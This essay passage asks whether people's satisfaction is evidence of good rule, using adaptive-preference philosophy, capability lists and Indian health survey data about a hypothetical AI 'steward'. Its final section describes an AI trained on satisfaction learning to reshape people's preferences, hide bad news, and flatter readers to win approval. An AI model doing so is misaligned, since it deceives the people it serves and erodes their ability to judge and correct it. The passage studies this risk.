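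A change in the ruler's behavior can also be evidence. Williams expects that when outside information and criticism undermine the myths a regime depends on, the regime may need more open coercion to survive. If the steward let critics of its textbooks speak freely for five years and needed no more police at the end than at the beginning, its support probably did not depend entirely on the textbooks.

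Rossi reports that Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene reject the principle, arguing that acceptance still carries considerable weight when power has produced it. They draw on the sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished obedience based on fear or advantage from obedience based on a belief that the ruler is entitled to rule. A state whose subjects share that belief can keep order with little brutality. Cozzaglio and Greene also argue that Williams can't exclude manufactured acceptance without a moral objection to influencing people's beliefs, and he wanted his theory to avoid such moral premises.

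Rossi replies that the objection need not be moral, because we can't tell whether a state has replaced domination with a genuine political order if the state distorts the understanding we use to judge it. In any case, Cozzaglio and Greene's point does not restore the survey's value as evidence. If its citizens accept its rule, the steward can govern with fewer police and prisons, which is good for everyone, but it could have this advantage no matter how badly it ran the hospitals.

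### Approval from people the ruler has not coerced

Aytac agrees that rulers should not be able to justify themselves through indoctrination, but argues that Williams's principle, which Williams uses to detect subtle forms of domination, also excludes the approval of people whom nobody is dominating.

A ruler might discriminate against one group, the outsiders, and so lead the rest of the population, the insiders, to see themselves and the ruler as belonging together. Psychologists have found that people favour their own group even when the division between groups is trivial, so discrimination by a state could easily have this effect. Suppose the insiders accept the ruler's claim to power solely because of this shared identity. Their acceptance then fails the critical theory principle, because the ruler's own use of power created that identity, even though the ruler coerced only the outsiders.

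Aytac compares the insiders to a citizen who hears that a police officer has arrested a violent man. She starts going out later at night, and may become careless about other dangers. The officer's power has influenced her and perhaps left her with false beliefs, but it would be odd to say the officer has coerced or dominated her.

Aytac argues that domination requires an imbalance between the ruler and the ruled, so even if the insiders have lost the important ability to judge their ruler without bias, that alone doesn't make them dominated. A propagandist knows what the public doesn't, but a ruler who shares the insiders' identity is probably as biased as they are. Aytac therefore proposes revising the principle to exclude people's acceptance only if the ruler exercised the power over them, directly or indirectly. The revised principle still excludes acceptance produced by indoctrination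 and censorship, but not the insiders' approval.

We can test the revision on the steward that confiscated the land of one family in twenty. Suppose the other families received none of the land but came to feel that the steward was on their side, and now say they are very satisfied with the steward. Under Aytac's revised principle, their acceptance counts, and the steward is legitimate at least in relation to them. This may be right if we want to know whom the steward dominates. Aytac says Williams's theory should be concerned with how people are treated, and that whether their beliefs are warranted is a separate question.

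Anyone using the survey as evidence must also ask the second question. The nineteen families' approval resulted from an injustice, so treating it as a sign of good government would be perverse. If bad stewards commit such injustices more often than good ones, the likelihood ratio of this approval is below 1. Williams's original principle is therefore safer than Aytac's revision for judging a ruler's conduct.

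Aytac's defence of the insiders also works less well for an AI steward, because it depends on the ruler being caught up in the same group feeling as the supporters. Aytac accepts that a ruler who sees through the feeling and exploits it is manipulating people. A steward that could predict how the confiscation would affect the nineteen families, and did not share their loyalties, would be closer to the manipulative ruler than to the biased one.

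### Preferences shaped by injustice

A ruler can also benefit from attitudes somebody else produced. The Blog of the APA's *Consent and the formation of preferences* (2026) gives the example of a patient who agrees to risky surgery because she believes only productive lives are valuable, a view she absorbed from films, school lessons and her parents. The surgeon did nothing to create this view, but her consent still seems less than fully effective. The steward might likewise have taken over a country in which women had learnt for centuries to expect little. If they are easily satisfied, the critical theory principle doesn't discount their approval, because the steward's power did not produce it.

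Enoch's theory covers this case. He argues that adaptive preferences are not fully autonomous if injustice helped to cause them, whoever was responsible for it. In one of his examples, a teenager who would most like to compose great music finds that she isn't talented enough, becomes a philosopher, and comes to prefer philosophy. In another, a young woman in a very conservative society goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need, and prefers it that way. Both have adapted to their circumstances, but only the young woman's preference results from injustice.

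This gives a different result from the tests that look only at what happened in a person's mind. Suppose the steward closed the border because of a plague abroad, and a woman who had hoped to emigrate gradually came to prefer staying. Now suppose it closed the border to keep wages down, and she went through the same mental process. Colburn's test would give the same result in both cases. Enoch's would show a lack of autonomy only in the second, assuming the closure was unjust there and justified in the first.

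Enoch also warns against calling a preference adaptive when a person has merely chosen the best of some bad options. A woman who becomes a man's third wife in a polygamous community may prefer that to staying single there, and still think an equal marriage would be better than either. Her preferences are her own, even though her options are unjust. In the steward's country, a man might say he prefers the steward to civil war, the only alternative he can imagine. We can learn from his answer how he views civil war, but very little about whether he has adapted.

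Enoch's criterion is of limited use for finding out whether a ruler governs well. We can't decide whether the woman's contentment lacks autonomy until we know whether the steward acted unjustly in closing the border, and if we know that, we know more about the steward than we could have learnt from her contentment. The criterion is more useful for answering a defender who admits the closure was unjust but says it no longer matters because everyone has accepted it. On Enoch's view, acceptance can't excuse an injustice that helped to cause it.

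According to Pettigrew's *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (2024), Enoch thinks that choices of this kind lose some of their usual protection against interference. A steward could therefore abuse the criterion by treating people unjustly and then citing the effects as grounds for overruling them. Enoch is tentative about the political implications, partly because he thinks it is valuable for people to have the final say over their own lives.

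### What the steward could afford to disclose

Colburn's idea of covert influence suggests a practical test of a ruler. For each thing the steward does that makes people more content, we can ask what would happen if it told them exactly what it was doing and why. The predictions below are again guesses.

| What makes people content | What the steward would have to admit | Likely effect on their contentment |
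|---|---|---|
| Good hospitals | "We spent the gas money on these, and here are the inspectors' figures" | Survives |
| Familiarity | "You are used to us, and people tend to like what they are used to" | Mostly survives |
| The closed border | "You probably stopped wanting to leave because you couldn't" | Survives in people who got over it, weakens in those who had talked themselves into disliking life abroad |
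| Lessons against ambition | "We taught you this so that you wouldn't ask for elections" | Falls in some people, survives in others |
| Timing of bad news | "We publish our failures when you are least likely to read about them" | Falls |
| Friendly replies to petitions | "Everyone gets this letter, and we then do what we had already planned" | Collapses |

In Guriev and Treisman's polls, approval of autocrats fell when people recognised covert censorship, which supports the prediction about news. But the disclosure has to be specific. The Beijing students knew in general that the government censored the news, and few looked for what it left out.

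A steward could disclose a practice in general while hiding its specific effects. It might announce that it sometimes arranges the news to promote public well-being, without telling citizens that this was why they had missed last month's report on the dam. Colburn's definition concerns the explanation of a particular preference, so the influence would still be covert if it stopped working when people learnt how it had affected them. Similarly, the cinema could post a notice that some films contain hidden advertising and still sell more ice cream to people who didn't know the advertising had worked on them that evening.

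An outside organisation could test this by telling a random half of a sample exactly how the steward had influenced what they read and learnt, then asking everyone about their satisfaction. Suppose the probability that approval holds steady among those told is 0.8 under a good steward and 0.4 under a bad one. If belief in good rule was 53 per cent after the original survey, steady approval would raise it to 69 per cent and a fall in approval would lower it to 27 per cent. The probability under a bad steward can't be much lower than 0.4, because some influences persist after people learn about them. Friedman's wife would still want to obey, and the young teacher might still be ashamed of her wish to vote.

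People might also become angry that someone had tried to influence them, even if the attempt had not changed their views. The organisation should therefore ask separately what they think of the hospitals, the courts and their own lives. If citizens who were told about the timing of bad news thought less of the steward's honesty but no less of its hospitals, their good opinion of the hospitals probably did not depend on the timing.

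### Whether approval earned through results should count

Taken literally, the critical theory principle would disqualify even the approval a ruler earns by governing well. Suppose the steward taxes people under threat of punishment and spends the money on clinics. A farmer's daughter survives an illness that would have killed her twenty years earlier, and the farmer now approves of the steward. The steward's coercive power produced his approval, so the principle would not count that approval in the steward's favor.

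Williams's reason for the principle shows why the farmer's approval should count. The farmer can learn the whole history of his approval, including the taxes and the threat of punishment, and still have a reason to approve, because his daughter is alive. The steward's power led him to approve only because it funded a clinic that cured her, and he noticed. If the steward had wasted the money, she would probably have died and he would think differently, so his approval is more likely under a good steward than under a bad one. A pupil who has merely memorised that the clinics are excellent would believe it whether or not they cured anyone.

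Rossi argues that once we have filtered out support that those in power have manufactured, the people who live under a government are best placed to judge what it does to them. They don't need to understand medicine or public finance to do this. The farmer may not know how the steward's clinics compare with those elsewhere, and he may credit the steward with benefits that came from the gas field. But these are ordinary gaps in his knowledge, and an observer can allow for them by comparing similar countries, which would be needed anyway.

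Satisfaction reports are harder to interpret when people judge real results by standards the ruler has taught them. Suppose the steward's schools have taught for twenty years that a ruler's only duty is to keep people alive and healthy. The young teacher looks up the inspectors' figures, finds that death rates are low, and says she is completely satisfied with the steward. She has checked the facts without relying on the steward, but the steward chose which facts she would think important. Her approval is good evidence about the clinics but hardly any evidence that good clinics make up for having no parliament, because she learnt to think so from the ruler that abolished parliament.

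## Comparing contentment with what people can actually do

The young teacher could look up the steward's death rates, but she had learnt from the steward which figures mattered. An observer with different ideas about what matters could check whether she may leave the country, refuse a posting, or help to choose who governs her. Under what we can call the conditions test, a population's satisfaction is strong evidence of good government only if people can also do and be the things that a decent life requires. The test applies however their contentment arose, but critics call it paternalistic because it depends on somebody's view of what a decent life requires.

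### What to check besides satisfaction

Sen judges how well people live by their capabilities and their functionings, the things they actually do or are, such as being well fed. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, but only the person who fasts has the capability to be well fed. The capabilities Sen named in 1987 include avoiding preventable illness, reading and writing, taking part in the life of the community, and appearing in public without shame.

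In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum turned this approach into a list of ten central capabilities. The right-hand column lists what an observer might check in the steward's country.

| Capability | What an observer could check |
|---|---|
| Life of normal length | Death rates at each age |
| Bodily health | Nutrition, shelter, medical examinations |
| Bodily integrity | Assaults, freedom to move about, choice over having children |
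| Senses, imagination and thought | Schools, universities, banned books |
| Emotions | Whether people can form attachments without constant fear |
| Practical reason | Freedom of conscience, freedom to plan one's own life |
| Affiliation | Freedom to meet, protection from humiliation and discrimination |
| Other species | Access to animals, plants and countryside |
| Play | Hours left after work and housework |
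| Control over one's environment | Political participation, secure property, access to jobs |

Nussbaum wants everyone to reach a minimum level of each capability, and she does not let plenty of one make up for a lack of another. Much of the evidence about whether people reach these minimums is public. In *Feminism and International Development*, her introduction to the book, she traces women's unequal capabilities partly to unequal rights to own property, make contracts and travel, which an observer can look up without asking anyone how satisfied she is.

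The steward's country would do well on health and badly on higher education, movement and political participation. The families who lost their land would do worse than everyone else on property. As with satisfaction, an observer must still separate the ruler's conduct from its luck. Kerala, a state in southern India, achieved long lifespans on a relatively low income, which is stronger evidence of good government than the same lifespans would be in a country made rich by a gas field.

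### Why the power to leave matters to people who stay

Sen's analysis of how families divide work and food suggests that the closed border harms the man of fifty even though he no longer wants to emigrate. Husband and wife both gain from living together but disagree about how to share the gains, and the one who would be worse off if the marriage ended tends to get the smaller share while it lasts.

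Sen starts from a model by the mathematician John Nash. Suppose we apply it to a country whose income of 100 goes partly to what citizens want (c) and partly to projects the steward favours (s). If cooperation broke down, citizens would have a life worth c₀ and the steward would have s₀. Nash's solution is the division that maximises

(c − c₀) × (s − s₀), where c + s = 100.

The least that citizens would accept is c₀, and the most the steward would give them is 100 − s₀. The solution lies halfway between:

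c = (100 + c₀ − s₀) ÷ 2.

If citizens could leave for a life worth 30 (c₀ = 30), and the steward would have only 10 without them, citizens get 60. If closing the border reduces c₀ to 0, they get 45. Every citizen bears the loss, including those who would never have left. The example illustrates only the direction of the effect, because Sen was writing about families and a sufficiently powerful ruler need not bargain.

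Sen thinks the Nash model leaves out people's perceptions. He expects people to get a worse deal if they attach little value to their own well-being, or if others think they contribute little. Adapted contentment may therefore cause bad treatment as well as hide it. Nurses who no longer see their long hours as bad for them won't ask for shorter ones, and the steward can spend the money elsewhere.

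An observer should ask what happens to people who refuse the steward something. Can a doctor turn down a posting to a remote district and still find work? Can parents withdraw a child from the lessons against ambition? Contentment is better evidence when people could have left, provided the observer also counts the unhappy people who did.

### Khader's definition

The philosopher Serene Khader defines adaptive preferences in terms of capabilities and similar goods. Her definition, from a 2011 book on women's empowerment, appears in Ingrid Robeyns's chapter on LibreTexts, *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. A preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, if she formed it in conditions that were bad for her basic flourishing, and if we do not think she would have formed it in conditions that were good for it.

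A farm worker in the steward's country might have chest pains but stay at home because she thinks clinics are for other people. Her preference meets all three conditions: it endangers her life, she grew up in a district whose only clinic turned farm families away, and people from districts with open clinics usually see a doctor about chest pains.

The midwife who once hoped to sit in parliament lost interest after the steward abolished it, so Elster might call her preference adaptive. Under Khader's definition it isn't adaptive, because a person can flourish without wanting to be a legislator. The blind man's contentment doesn't count as adaptive under that definition either, unless someone can show that blindness conflicts with basic flourishing, and Barnes denies that it does.

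Khader refers to basic flourishing because cultures agree more about the basics than about the rest of a good life. This makes the definition harder to abuse, but it may also exclude losses above the basic level. Someone who has lost interest in university might be healthy, safe and literate, and the lost interest might then not count as an adaptive preference under Khader's definition.

The third condition depends on what people would have wanted in other circumstances, which is as hard to establish here as it was in the counterfactual desire test. But an observer who suspects the farm worker's preference can get some evidence by looking at what similar people want where the clinics are open.

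### Illness that people do not report

Health is the best place to test this because doctors can examine people as well as question them. *Health* (Sen, 2002), an editorial, compared Indian states. Kerala had the country's highest literacy and a life expectancy of about 74 years, yet its people reported by far the most illness. Bihar, a poor northern state with low life expectancy and very bad schools and medical services, was among the states that reported the least. Ranking the states from least to most reported illness almost exactly reversed their ranking by life expectancy. Americans reported even higher rates of the same illnesses than Keralans did, so self-reports alone would imply that Bihar was healthier than the United States.

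Sen's explanation is that people with education and good doctors learn to recognise illness, while people without them take treatable symptoms for a normal part of life. He accepts patients as the final authority on whether they are in pain, but not on whether they have tuberculosis.

The pattern has lasted. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, reviewed national surveys from 1953 to 2014 and found reported illness consistently above the national average in Kerala and consistently below it in Bihar. Mukherjee (2024), in *Health and Curative Health Care in Bihar*, found the same low reporting in Bihar in the last four national survey rounds. But Bihar's men now rank eighth among the major states for life expectancy, while its women rank sixteenth. In most Indian states women can expect to live four to six years longer than men, but not in Bihar. An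 observer who looked only at men, or only at reported illness, would miss how poorly Bihar's women fare.

If disadvantage stops people noticing illness, as Sen proposes, poor and uneducated people should report less of it than their richer neighbours. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) tested this with Indian survey data in *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?* and found the reverse. Srinivasan and colleagues write that, in the 2009 study, the odds of reporting any illness were 49 per cent higher among people with no formal education. They reached the same conclusion from the 2014 survey.

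These results count against a simple version of Sen's claim, but poor people can report more illness than the rich and still leave much of their illness unreported. Suppose 60 per cent of poor people are ill and half of them say so, while 30 per cent of rich people are ill and four-fifths of them say so. Then 30 per cent of the poor and 24 per cent of the rich report illness, so the gap looks like 6 percentage points when it is really 30. The state where people live may also affect what they report, separately from their own income, because everyone in a state with many doctors hears more about disease. To find out how much illness goes unreported, researchers need to test people for illness as well as question them.

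*The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compares self-reports with measurements, using a 2010 survey of people aged 45 to 85 in four Indian states. Interviewers asked 1,149 people whether a health professional had ever told them they had high blood pressure, then took three blood pressure readings from most of them.

| State | Reported high blood pressure | Tested positive | Share of positives who had not reported it |
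|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 3% | 47% | 94% |
| Karnataka | 16% | 41% | 74% |
| Punjab | 20% | 54% | 75% |
| Kerala | 33% | 33% | 57% |
| All four | 17% | 43% | 77% |

Rajasthan looks eleven times healthier than Kerala when judged by reported illness, but considerably less healthy when judged by tests. Kerala's reported and measured averages agree only because opposite errors cancel out. More than half of the people there with high blood pressure did not report it, while 28 per cent of those who tested normal said they had it, though some of these may have been taking medicine that worked.

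The gap for lung disease was wider still. Only 4 per cent reported a chronic lung disease, but a breathing test found obstructed airways in 43 per cent. Of those with obstructed airways, 96 per cent had not reported any such disease. The lung figures are less reliable, since only 577 people had usable results.

Probably little of this is adaptation. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so there may be nothing to get used to. The question was also about diagnosis, so somebody who had never seen a doctor would correctly answer no. Onur and Velamuri note that the gap between reported and measured high blood pressure was about as large in an English study, and England has plenty of doctors. The results show how little people may know about their own condition, but not that hardship has lowered anyone's standards.

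Ignorance, though, can mislead us about a ruler as much as adaptation does. Onur and Velamuri calculate that estimating the effects of high blood pressure from reported rather than measured cases would give figures about 83 per cent too small. Anyone who used reported illness to study how much illness lowers satisfaction in the steward's country would conclude that it had little effect. And if the steward opened clinics in a neglected province, reported illness would rise as doctors diagnosed people, even while fewer of them died.

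Jyani, Prinja and colleagues (2023), in *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, came closer to testing people's standards. They gave 2,311 adults in five Indian states descriptions of poor health and asked how many years of life they would give up to avoid ten years in each condition. Someone who thinks seven healthy years are as good as ten years in a condition values it at 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7. As with anchoring vignettes, different people judge the same descriptions.

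Jyani and colleagues concluded that differences in social position do not explain inequalities in reported illness. Ill people also gave the same conditions lower values than healthy people did, whereas people who had adapted to illness would probably mind it less. But Sen's argument about Bihar concerned whether people notice their own illnesses, not how they value illnesses described to them. Valuations also differed from state to state, which is consistent with his view that the society around a person affects how she judges her health.

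The widows near Calcutta remain a striking case, but a narrow one, because the survey covered only the village of Singur. Srinivasan and colleagues list it as India's first public health survey. Later studies give good reason to distrust self-reported health in general, but less reason to think that the most deprived people always report the least illness.

### Sensible bargains

Sen and Nussbaum can be right about people's conditions and still be wrong about their preferences. Uma Narayan's *Minds of Their Own* (2002) discusses women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi who veil and live largely in seclusion. Narayan describes them as bargaining, though outsiders may suppose that they have no will of their own or that men simply force them to comply. The women know that seclusion restricts their movement and education, and some complain about it, but it also brings them respect and security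 that they can't have without the restrictions. A woman who accepts this arrangement has therefore not shown that she likes every part of it.

In *Adaptive Preference* (2007), the philosopher H. E. Baber reinterprets Nussbaum's own cases, including that of Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln because the alternative was to earn nothing. Her choice showed that she preferred low wages to no wages, but nobody offered her the better-paid work that the men did. If she would have taken that work, her preferences were ordinary and only her options were bad. On Baber's view, we can then condemn the kiln for giving Jayamma less than she wanted, without relying on a list of capabilities or calling her preferences defective.

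I think Baber is right about many such cases, and this helps critics of the steward. The man who prefers the steward to civil war may be making a sensible bargain, which is very little to the steward's credit. But Baber's reading applies only if people still want the better option. It fits Jayamma if she thinks she has a bad deal, and fits less well if she sees nothing wrong with how the kiln divides the work. It does not fit the Andhra Pradesh women at all if they really felt no lack of clean water before the government programme.

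In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), the philosopher Dale Dorsey raises a different challenge. He accepts that some adaptive preferences are poor guides to a person's welfare, but argues that being adaptive is not what makes them so. Suppose two women now love nursing. One always wanted to be a nurse, while the other wanted to be a surgeon until the steward closed the medical school. If both care about the work equally and for the same reasons, it is hard to see why nursing should be worse for the second woman because of how she came to it. Now suppose a mother prefers to go hungry so that her sons can eat. Her preference is a poor guide to her own welfare because it is about her sons' welfare, and it would still be a poor guide if she lived in a rich country with every option open to her.

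If Dorsey is right, an observer judging how well people's lives are going should stop asking whether their preferences are adaptive. Adaptation still matters for judging the ruler, because the second nurse might have been just as content if the steward had kept the medical school open.

### Who writes the list

In *Reasoning About Well-Being* (2006), the philosopher Alison Jaggar argues that Nussbaum's list is itself paternalistic. Nussbaum presents the list as the product of long discussion across cultures and as open to revision. Jaggar objects that Nussbaum's method lets the philosopher decide whose views count and gives the people whose lives are in question no secure share in that authority.

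This comparison risks circular reasoning. Suppose a citizen says that political participation does not belong on the list. If we dismiss her view as adaptive because she lacks political participation, and our only reason for thinking the lack harms her is that participation is on the list, then no citizen could ever count as disagreeing. The steward could use the same reasoning in reverse, by drawing up a list headed by order and health and attributing any demand for elections to bad schooling.

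Khader begins the reply by setting limits on diagnosing adaptive preferences. Robeyns lists three mistakes that Khader warns observers against, all easy to make in the steward's country. An observer might mistake an external obstacle for a state of mind, and decide that a woman lacks ambition when her obstacle is that no bus runs home after the evening shift. He might overlook a trade-off, such as when a man turns down a better job to look after his father. Or he might fail to recognise a good life because it is unlike his own, and pity a family of herders for owning so little.

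Even when a diagnosis passes these checks, Khader does not think it permits overruling anyone. A development worker who suspects that women are eating too little because of an adaptive preference would first talk with them about how it affects their lives. The women might explain that they eat in the fields, or that asking for more food would start a fight. If the suspicion is confirmed, the worker and the women would look together for a way to change things. Khader can therefore accept much of what Narayan and Baber say, since an outsider would discover the bargain through this conversation.

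Sen goes further and declines to endorse any fixed list of capabilities. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he argues that the right list depends on its purpose, and that theorists should not settle it once and for all without public discussion. Discussion also helps people discover what they value, which they may never have considered. Nussbaum has answered that a theory of justice must commit to some content, because if every freedom is negotiable, a society might leave out the ones its weakest members most need.

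Nussbaum's worry becomes more serious when people have adapted. Robeyns notes that a group brought up to expect little may leave a capability off its list because it seems unachievable, though modest social changes would bring it within reach. The development researcher David Clark observes in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being* that writers often cite adaptation as a reason to measure capabilities instead of satisfaction, but seldom discuss the problems it also causes for capabilities.

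Adaptive preferences cause trouble even with a perfect list of capabilities, because people may not use the capabilities they have. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's study of Britons born in 1970. Among those who could have stayed in full-time education at sixteen, past deprivation strongly influenced who did. If a treaty reopened the steward's universities and hardly anyone enrolled, an observer who checked only whether they were open would conclude that the capability had been restored.

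This does not show that everyone adapts. Robeyns also quotes Clark's judgement that the evidence offers only limited support for the adaptation argument and is often hard to interpret. An observer who starts by assuming that every contented citizen has adapted will make all three of the mistakes Khader identifies.

### A healthy country that cannot govern itself

Suppose the steward reopens the universities and the border, compensates the families who lost their land, and runs the best hospitals on the continent. People live to eighty-five and say they are happy. They still have no parliament, no vote and no means of replacing the steward. The country would score about as well as anywhere in the world on health, education, income and freedom to travel.

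Some widely used measures have this gap. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income, so the United Arab Emirates can rank in its highest category although its people do not elect their rulers. Nussbaum's list includes political control, but an average could still bury it. If the steward's country scored 9 out of 10 on nine capabilities and 0 on political control, its average would be

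(9 × 9 + 0) ÷ 10 = 8.1,

and it would beat a democracy that scored 8 on everything. Sen warns that capabilities are diverse and have no common unit, so any average depends on weights that somebody chose. Nussbaum's separate minimum for each capability avoids the problem, since no number of hospitals can lift the country above the minimum for political control.

A defender of the steward may ask why political control should be on the list if the citizens are healthy and do not miss it. One answer is that taking part in decisions about one's society is good in itself. Not everyone accepts that, and people who have never voted may be the least likely to. Another answer, which should persuade even someone who cares only about health, is that political control can help protect people's health. Sen has long argued that famines do not occur in functioning democracies, because governments that face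 elections and a free press have strong reasons to prevent them. The steward's twenty good years do not guarantee that it will keep governing well. If it began making worse decisions, its citizens would have no way to stop it, and today's death rates don't reflect that.

Political control can therefore be evidence about a ruler as well as a good for the ruled. Suppose, for illustration, that good stewards keep people healthy and educated with a probability of 0.9 and bad ones with a probability of 0.5, since almost any ruler benefits from a healthy population. Good health and schooling then multiply the odds of good rule by 1.8, which raises belief that the steward is good from 53 per cent after the satisfaction survey to 67 per cent. Suppose also that 60 per cent of good stewards and 10 per cent of bad ones let citizens replace them, and that within each group this is independent of health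 and schooling. If the steward allows replacement, belief rises to 92 per cent. If it does not, belief falls to 47 per cent, which is lower than before health and schooling were considered. Someone who thinks good rule includes self-government would not need the calculation, because she would already count a steward that nobody can remove as a failure.

Political control is harder to measure than blood pressure. The steward could hold a referendum every month with healthy turnout, choose all the questions and win every time. An observer should look instead for occasions when citizens opposed something the steward clearly wanted and got their way. If there have been none in twenty years, it is more likely that citizens have no real power to refuse than that the steward has been unusually good at anticipating what they want.

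### Choosing the list when the ruler is on trial

The steward should not write the list of capabilities, for the same reason that it should not keep the death records. Its citizens have a much better claim to write the list, since they have to live with the results. But if they have adapted, they will tend to leave out just those capabilities that the steward took away, and the steward will then look blameless when judged by their list. Foreigners have not adapted to the steward's rule, but they may know little about the country, and a neighbouring government may want the steward to fail.

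One solution is to use a list that people wrote before the steward took power, such as the rights in the old constitution, since the steward cannot have influenced them. But the list may reflect their prejudices. If only men drafted it, they may have left out protection from violent husbands, and the steward might deserve great credit for something the list omits.

Citizens could therefore be free to add to the old list but find it difficult to remove anything from it. This asymmetry suits the way adaptation works, since people who have adapted drop what they have lost more readily than they demand things they never wanted. But a list that only grows will eventually contain something that every ruler fails to provide. The asymmetry would also preserve mistakes, such as a right to keep servants, which might have seemed essential to the people who wrote the constitution.

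To remove an item from the list, citizens might have to show that people outside the steward's influence also consider it unimportant. An assembly chosen by lot could hear from emigrants, people old enough to remember parliament, and the families who lost their land, then vote in secret on each proposed deletion. If the young want to delete elections while the old and the emigrants want to keep them, elections should stay on the list until people have had a chance to vote in a few. The same assembly should fix the minimum for each capability before it sees any results. Otherwise the steward's defenders could set the minimum for health at the country's current life expectancy, and the steward's critics could set it a year higher.

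## When the ruler is an AI that shapes what people want

The adaptation that Elster describes can happen without the ruler's help, though the ruler benefits from it. An AI steward may actively cause such adaptation if its designers reward it for keeping people satisfied. It can raise its score by improving people's lives or by changing what they want, and changing what they want may be easier.

Designers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and repeats those that earn more reward. Suppose the steward opens clinics in one province and, in another, revises school lessons so that pupils expect less of clinics. If satisfaction, and therefore reward, rises equally in both provinces but the lessons cost a tenth as much, the steward will learn to revise lessons, even if it has no wish to deceive anyone.

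Human rulers have also tried to change what people want, but with cruder tools. An AI steward that sees how millions of people respond to each lesson, headline and letter could find ways to influence them that no official would have thought of. It might even get people used to hardships they don't normally adapt to. The Germans who stayed dissatisfied while they were poor did not live under a system searching for ways to make poverty feel acceptable. Under a steward that does search for them, widespread satisfaction is weaker evidence against mass poverty or unemployment than elsewhere.

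### A reward function that can change

Most mathematical models of how an AI should serve people assume that what people want stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In the usual model, called a Markov decision process, the world is in some state s, the AI takes an action, and the world moves to a new state. A reward function R scores each step, and the AI tries to get the highest total. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges what happens. The AI's actions can change θ as well as s, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The total is then

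R_θ(step 1) + R_θ(step 2) + … + R_θ(last step),

and someone has to decide which θ to use for each step. When the steward closed the universities, s changed at once, while θ changed over the following years. A woman who was eighteen at the time would have scored the closure very low then, and might hardly mark it down now.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom an AI can expose to conspiracy theories or leave alone. In his natural state of mind, Bob scores exposure at −100. But exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposure at +100. If the AI then leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. Suppose leaving him alone from the start scores 0. If the AI instead exposes him n times in a row, the total score is 100(n − 2) by the preferences he has at each step, −100n by the preferences he started with, and 100n by those he ends up with.

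| Times exposed | By Bob's preferences at each step | By his initial preferences | By his final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 | +300 |
| 20 | +1,800 | −2,000 | +2,000 |

If each step is judged by the preferences Bob has at the time, the benefits of exposure equal its harms after two steps and exceed them from the third. Exposure is never a net benefit by his initial preferences, but it is one immediately by his final preferences, because those are the preferences of a conspiracy theorist.

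The last row could describe the steward's twenty years. Suppose people hated losing parliament in the first year but have approved of its absence ever since. The steward would score very well if we added up the annual satisfaction surveys, and better still if we asked people today to judge the whole period. If we had asked the same people before the steward took power, they would have condemned all twenty years.

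Initial preferences can be the wrong ones to use. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, an AI serving his initial preferences would keep exposing him to conspiracy theories forever, and if he happened to stop believing them, it would draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

They also point out that the same numbers can describe influence that looks desirable. If the example involved piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and a child hated them at first but later loved them, her final preferences would seem the better guide. Because the mathematics is the same in both cases, distinguishing propaganda from education requires a view about which ways of changing people are legitimate.

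### Why a longer reign increases the temptation

Influencing people often lowers their satisfaction at first and raises it later, so it increases total satisfaction only if the AI has enough time. If the steward's lessons against ambition lower satisfaction by a total of 5 points while people resent them, and add half a point a year afterwards, there is a net gain once the increase has lasted more than ten years.

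Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where a person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the original one after the AI has changed it. Suppose her long-run average score would be higher after the change than the best she could get without it. An AI that maximises her satisfaction, judged at each step by the preferences she has at that point, will then have an incentive to change her if it plans far enough ahead. The gain eventually outweighs any initial loss because it continues indefinitely, while the loss occurs only once.

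A shorter planning horizon would not remove the problem. A recommender system that optimizes only for the next click will offer clickbait, which people enjoy opening and later learn to distrust. A system that planned further ahead would account for that loss of trust and might avoid clickbait. A steward that optimized only for this year's survey would have little reason to spend a decade re-educating people, but it would still have a strong reason to hide the report on the dam.

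### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers could give an AI when people's preferences change. They find that each one either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

| What the AI tries to achieve | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction by people's preferences at each moment | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
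| Satisfaction by their final preferences | Any influence is acceptable if people approve of it afterwards |
| Satisfaction by their initial preferences | People can't change their minds, or end up miserable |
| Satisfaction by the preferences they would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help them develop better ones, and may still influence them |
| Satisfaction at each moment, but only if preferences develop as they would have without the AI | This rules out useful influence such as teaching |
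| Satisfaction at the next step only | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay, and the AI is less capable |
| Satisfaction by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the AI may still influence people away from it |
| An outcome at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences people could come to have | Often only inaction qualifies |

An AI that serves only people's initial preferences can make them miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will encourage him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it still goes by what he wanted at the start. So an AI can change people's preferences even when it serves only their initial ones.

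Existing AI systems resemble some of the riskier entries. Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly follow users' preferences at each moment. Developers often train chatbots on people's judgements of answers they have already read, which is closer to using final preferences. A chatbot can get favourable judgements by flattering the reader or hiding information.

Under the last objective in the table, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, an action qualifies only if no set of preferences that the AI could produce in people would rank it below inaction. The awkward result is that a steward with more ways of changing people may do fewer things for them. For example, if the steward could turn citizens against vaccines, a vaccination campaign would not qualify, even if it never did so, because some of the preferences it could produce would object to the campaign.

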